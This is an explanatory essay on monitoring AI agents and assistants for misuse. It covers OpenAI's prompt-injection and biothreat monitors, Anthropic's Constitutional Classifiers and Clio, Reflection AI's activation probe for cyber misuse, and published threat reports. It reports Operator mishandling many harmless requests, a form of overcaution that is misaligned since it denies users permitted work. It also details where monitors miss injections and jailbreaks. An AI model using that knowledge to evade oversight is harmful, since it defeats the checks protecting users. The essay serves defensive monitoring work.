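An agent reads web pages and emails that strangers wrote, so its monitors have to check more than the user's messages. OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company reused ChatGPT's tests for forbidden requests. Like GPT-4o, Operator avoided every unsafe answer on the standard set, but it handled only 55% of the harmless requests properly, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. The chat tests also didn't cover new risks such as buying illicit goods, so OpenAI wrote tests for those.

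Prompt injection needed a new monitor, which pauses Operator when the screen seems to contain malicious instructions. It caught 76 of 77 red-teaming attempts and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or 0.34%. But a task may involve many screens. If false alarms were independent, about 15% of harmless 50-screen tasks would be paused at least once.

OpenAI could also improve the monitor quickly. After red teamers found new attacks, it raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in one day, though it doesn't explain whether the 99% includes attacks that the updated monitor had never seen. Either way, a company doesn't need months of logs to fix a gap that a tester has already found.

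In March 2025, OpenAI offered the model behind Operator to developers and carried over the checks for prompt injection and sensitive websites. Developers could run the model outside a browser, where a successful injection can do more damage, and could automate spam or fraud on a larger scale. OpenAI expanded its monitoring for these risks but published no new accuracy figures for the existing checks.

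ChatGPT agent, which followed in July 2025, can also run code and read a user's files. Its monitors for biological threats scan the user's messages, the agent's use of tools and its final output. As with Safety Reasoner, a fast classifier flags anything about biology, and a reasoning model then judges it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a recall of 96% for the first stage and 84% for the second. If the two stages' errors are independent, together they would catch about 80% of dangerous content. The figure for ordinary traffic is probably higher, because OpenAI tested the second stage on hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed.

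Judging an agent's conversations only by their content can work barely better than chance. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 records of agents at work. A monitor that judged the content of the conversation had an AUC of 0.52 on prompt injection, where 0.5 is chance. The same model reached 0.985 when told to judge the agent's actions instead. Another monitor, which extracted relevant passages before judging the action, reached 0.990.

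The difference is large because the benign records contain the same malicious instructions as the harmful ones, but the agent refuses to follow them. A monitor that looks for malicious text therefore finds it in both groups. Such a monitor would help a company investigate who is attacking its agent, but it can't show whether the agent obeyed.

The choice between judging content and judging actions mattered much less when a user split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, with an AUC of 0.96 for content and 0.95 for actions. One model, Gemma 4, completed all the records and simulated the agent's tool results, so real agents may be harder to monitor.

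### Writing the misuse before it happens

A company can also generate examples of misuse before launch. OpenAI used GPT-3 in 2022 to fill gaps in public data, while Anthropic based whole classifiers on generated text. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content that are allowed and forbidden. For example, recipes for mustard are allowed, but recipes for mustard gas are not.
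2. Have a language model write many requests and answers of each kind.
3. Rewrite them in other languages and in the styles of known jailbreaks.
4. Train one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as the model writes them.

The allowed examples are as important as the forbidden ones. Probes trained on one malicious and one benign dataset learned to recognise wording instead of harm. Including allowed examples that share words with forbidden ones, such as a question about mustard, helps keep a classifier from relying on wording alone.

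On 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by about 24%. Anthropic could measure the change in refusals because it already had traffic. A new company can generate attacks, but it can't measure how often its classifier mistakenly blocks real users until it has some.

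The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, describes a system that evaluates each answer together with the request that led to it. Classifiers that need little computation screen all the traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to a second classifier that needs more. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic and used one-fortieth as much computation as a version that ran the second classifier on every exchange.

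### Reflection AI's probe for cyber misuse

Generated data work less well when the forbidden activity looks like ordinary professional work, as hacking often does. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI could measure the difference because they had both simulated and real conversations. Their probe reads the activations of Beam, the company's language model, and scores every token for harmful cyber activity.

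To generate conversations, they started with aims based on public catalogues of hacking techniques. These included writing a patch, which is always harmless, stealing passwords, which is always harmful, and scanning a network, which can be either depending on the purpose. They then described a setting, such as a server at a power plant, and either built it or had a language model simulate it. Another language model played the user and adapted its requests to the agent's replies.

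A third model divided each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. It judged every chunk by answering a fixed set of policy questions, and labelled the chunk only if all the plausible answers led to the same verdict. A harmful request followed by a refusal therefore produces one harmful chunk and one harmless chunk.

The training set has 1,041,072 labelled chunks, 22% of them harmful, from 52,387 conversations. A third of the conversations came from simulation and 14% from outside vendors. The other 53% came from deployment, and a company doesn't have that kind of data before launch.

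The probe is a recurrent network, which updates a running summary of the conversation after each token. It has about 350,000 parameters, compared with Beam's 501 billion. Running it on an extra graphics processor for 64 simultaneous users reduced Beam's output by only 0.6%.

Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with general-purpose language models, including Kimi K3, that read the text. They set each monitor's cut-offs to flag at most 5% of the benign conversations in a validation set, then applied the same cut-offs to a separate test set.

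| | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Benign chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Benign conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe leads by 20 points on individual chunks but by only 1.5 points on whole conversations, because a monitor has to catch only one of the harmful chunks in a conversation. A company deciding which users to investigate would therefore gain little from the probe's accuracy at this setting. The lead on chunks matters more for interrupting an agent at the right moment, but in 28% of the harmful conversations the probe's first alert came after the first harmful chunk.

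Under a stricter limit of flagging 1% of benign conversations, the probe caught 80% of the harmful conversations and Kimi K3 caught 65%. The probe probably did better partly because it was trained on labels from the same process as the test set's, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and a single attempt at each chunk.

Most of the flagged chunks that had been labelled benign were in harmful conversations. The probe flagged 21% of the chunks labelled benign in those conversations, but only 0.8% of chunks in entirely benign conversations. The researchers read some of the flagged chunks from harmful conversations, and many appeared to be harmful, so the probe had sometimes found harm that the labelling model missed.

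### Simulated users and real ones

The results vary widely by where the conversations came from. Gray Swan and Handshake are the two vendors.

| Source | Harmful caught, 5% setting | Benign flagged, 5% setting | Harmful caught, 1% setting | Benign flagged, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 97.8% | 2.5% | 92.1% | 0.2% |
| Deployment | 92.5% | 6.9% | 72.7% | 1.3% |
| Gray Swan | 89.8% | 19.3% | 77.0% | 1.8% |
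| Handshake | 98.1% | 9.6% | 93.2% | 3.6% |

At the 1% setting, the probe missed 8% of harmful conversations in the simulation and 27% in deployment. It also flagged benign conversations about six times as often in deployment as in the simulation. A company that tested only on its own simulation would greatly overestimate how well the monitor works in deployment. The 19.3% for Gray Swan is imprecise, with a standard error of nearly nine percentage points.

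All these results come from a probe that had trained on every source. Alfano and colleagues also trained one on simulated conversations alone, using a similar number of chunks. They report a version of AUC that covers only false-positive rates up to 10%. Converted into the average recall over that range, their results are:

| Training data | Recall on new simulated conversations | Recall on deployment and vendor conversations |
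|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 88% | 43% |
| All sources | 87% | 69% |

The 43% figure is the closest to what a company without logs could expect. Adding deployment and vendor data raised it by 26 points and lowered the simulation result by only one point. Vendor data are available before launch, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the deployment data.

The larger cause of the loss was probably what people asked for and how they asked, which the simulation didn't fully cover. The simulated tools weren't the main cause. On conversations where the tools really ran, a probe trained only on conversations with simulated tools had an average recall about two points lower than one trained on real tools, a difference small enough to be chance.

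A company can't simply move the probe to another product, because the probe reads the activations of one particular model, but it can reuse the labelled conversations to train a new probe. Alfano and colleagues took conversations produced by other models, ran them through Beam, and trained the probe on the resulting activations. When the training conversations came from a DeepSeek model instead of Beam, average recall on Beam's own conversations fell by between five and six points. A company that replaces its language model twice a year can therefore use a well-labelled set of conversations for longer than the probe trained on it.

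### What a 5% flag rate means in ordinary traffic

The assistant had 10,000 sessions in its first three weeks. Suppose that users sought help with a cyberattack in ten of them, and that the probe had the same recall as on Reflection's deployment data.

| | False flags | Attacks caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of benign sessions flagged | 500 | 9 | 2% |
| 5% setting, benign sessions like ordinary coding | 56 | 9 | 14% |
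| 1% setting, benign sessions like ordinary coding | 9 | 7 | 45% |

The first row uses the 5% limit as the false-alarm rate for ordinary users. They should trigger fewer alarms than that, because the limit applied to benign conversations chosen to be difficult. The other rows use results from SWE-chat, a collection of real people's sessions with coding agents. The probe flagged 18 of SWE-chat's 3,217 benign sessions (0.56%) at the 5% setting and three at the 1% setting. With only three flags to estimate from, the nine false flags in the last row could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 27.

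Security staff who use the assistant would trigger many more false alarms than users who write ordinary code. At the 1% setting, the probe flagged 2.0% of 750 harmless requests about cybersecurity, more than 20 times its rate on SWE-chat. Kimi K3 flagged only one of those requests at the same setting, but it also caught fewer harmful requests (58%, compared with 68% for the probe).

The probe did well against recorded attacks. Gray Swan's automated red teamer had made 15,507 attempts to get harmful help from Beam, and 8.3% had succeeded. When Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attempts, the probe flagged most of them, which cut the success rate to 0.56%. However, the red teamer received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt. Even so, at least one successful attempt went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours it had attempted.

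### Looking for misuse that nobody listed

A constitution or a catalogue of hacking techniques covers only the abuse that its authors thought of. Anthropic has published two methods for finding other kinds of abuse. Both summarise what people do instead of testing it against a list.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the first in *Clio*. A language model summarises each conversation without identifying details. The system then groups similar summaries and gives each group a title, so staff can see broad patterns without reading individual conversations. On 19,476 generated conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This test did not measure how well Clio finds rare abuse.

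Clio uncovered a network of automated accounts that wrote spam to manipulate search engines. The pattern across accounts broke Anthropic's rules, even though no single conversation did. Clio also revealed mistakes by existing classifiers, such as flagging users' requests for help with their own CVs because the text contained personal details.

Clio leaves out groups that are too small, to protect privacy. The assistant's ten or so abusive sessions, divided among phishing, romance scams and anything new, might never form a group large enough for Clio to show. It is better suited to abuse that many accounts repeat.

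Anthropic developed the second method to monitor agents that operate a computer, and described it in *Monitoring Computer Use via Hierarchical Summarization* (2025). A language model summarises each interaction, then summarises those summaries, so that reviewers can see the overall pattern of a customer's activity. For example, clicking on one advertisement is harmless, but clicking on thousands may be fraud. A classifier that judges one action at a time would miss this, no matter how many labels it was trained on.

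A new company could use this method from its first day because it requires no labelled cases. The company could also afford to summarise all 10,000 sessions. But someone still has to read the results and decide what counts as abuse, and a summary may leave out the detail that would have identified a scammer.

### What companies have caught

AI companies also publish reports on misuse they have stopped, which a new company can use to learn what to look for. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. It also describes a Telegram bot, with more than 10,000 monthly users, that used AI models to help write messages for romance scams. Such a bot, like resold access, can let thousands of people use a model through one account.

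Three months later, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same coding agent against about 30 targets. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Detectors trained on requests for advice would detect less of a campaign like this, because most of the evidence is in the agent's actions.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that they mostly used AI to speed up familiar methods. If so, an older platform's data on the aims and organisation of fraud should remain useful, even when requests to an assistant look nothing like messages to a victim.

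New kinds of abuse do appear, though. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in 2026 were copying Claude's abilities, which would never have happened on a messaging platform. The rate of abuse can also change quickly. Alfano and colleagues describe a general increase in cyberattacks in October 2026, after AI models had found critical flaws in widely used software. A base rate estimated in September could have been badly out of date by November.

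These reports cover only the cases that companies caught and chose to publish, so they can't show how common each kind of abuse is. They probably overrepresent large operations, which leave more traces and are more interesting to read about. A new company could write test conversations based on the romance-scam bot and cover it in its written policy, but it would still need a random sample of its own sessions to learn roughly how many such customers it had.
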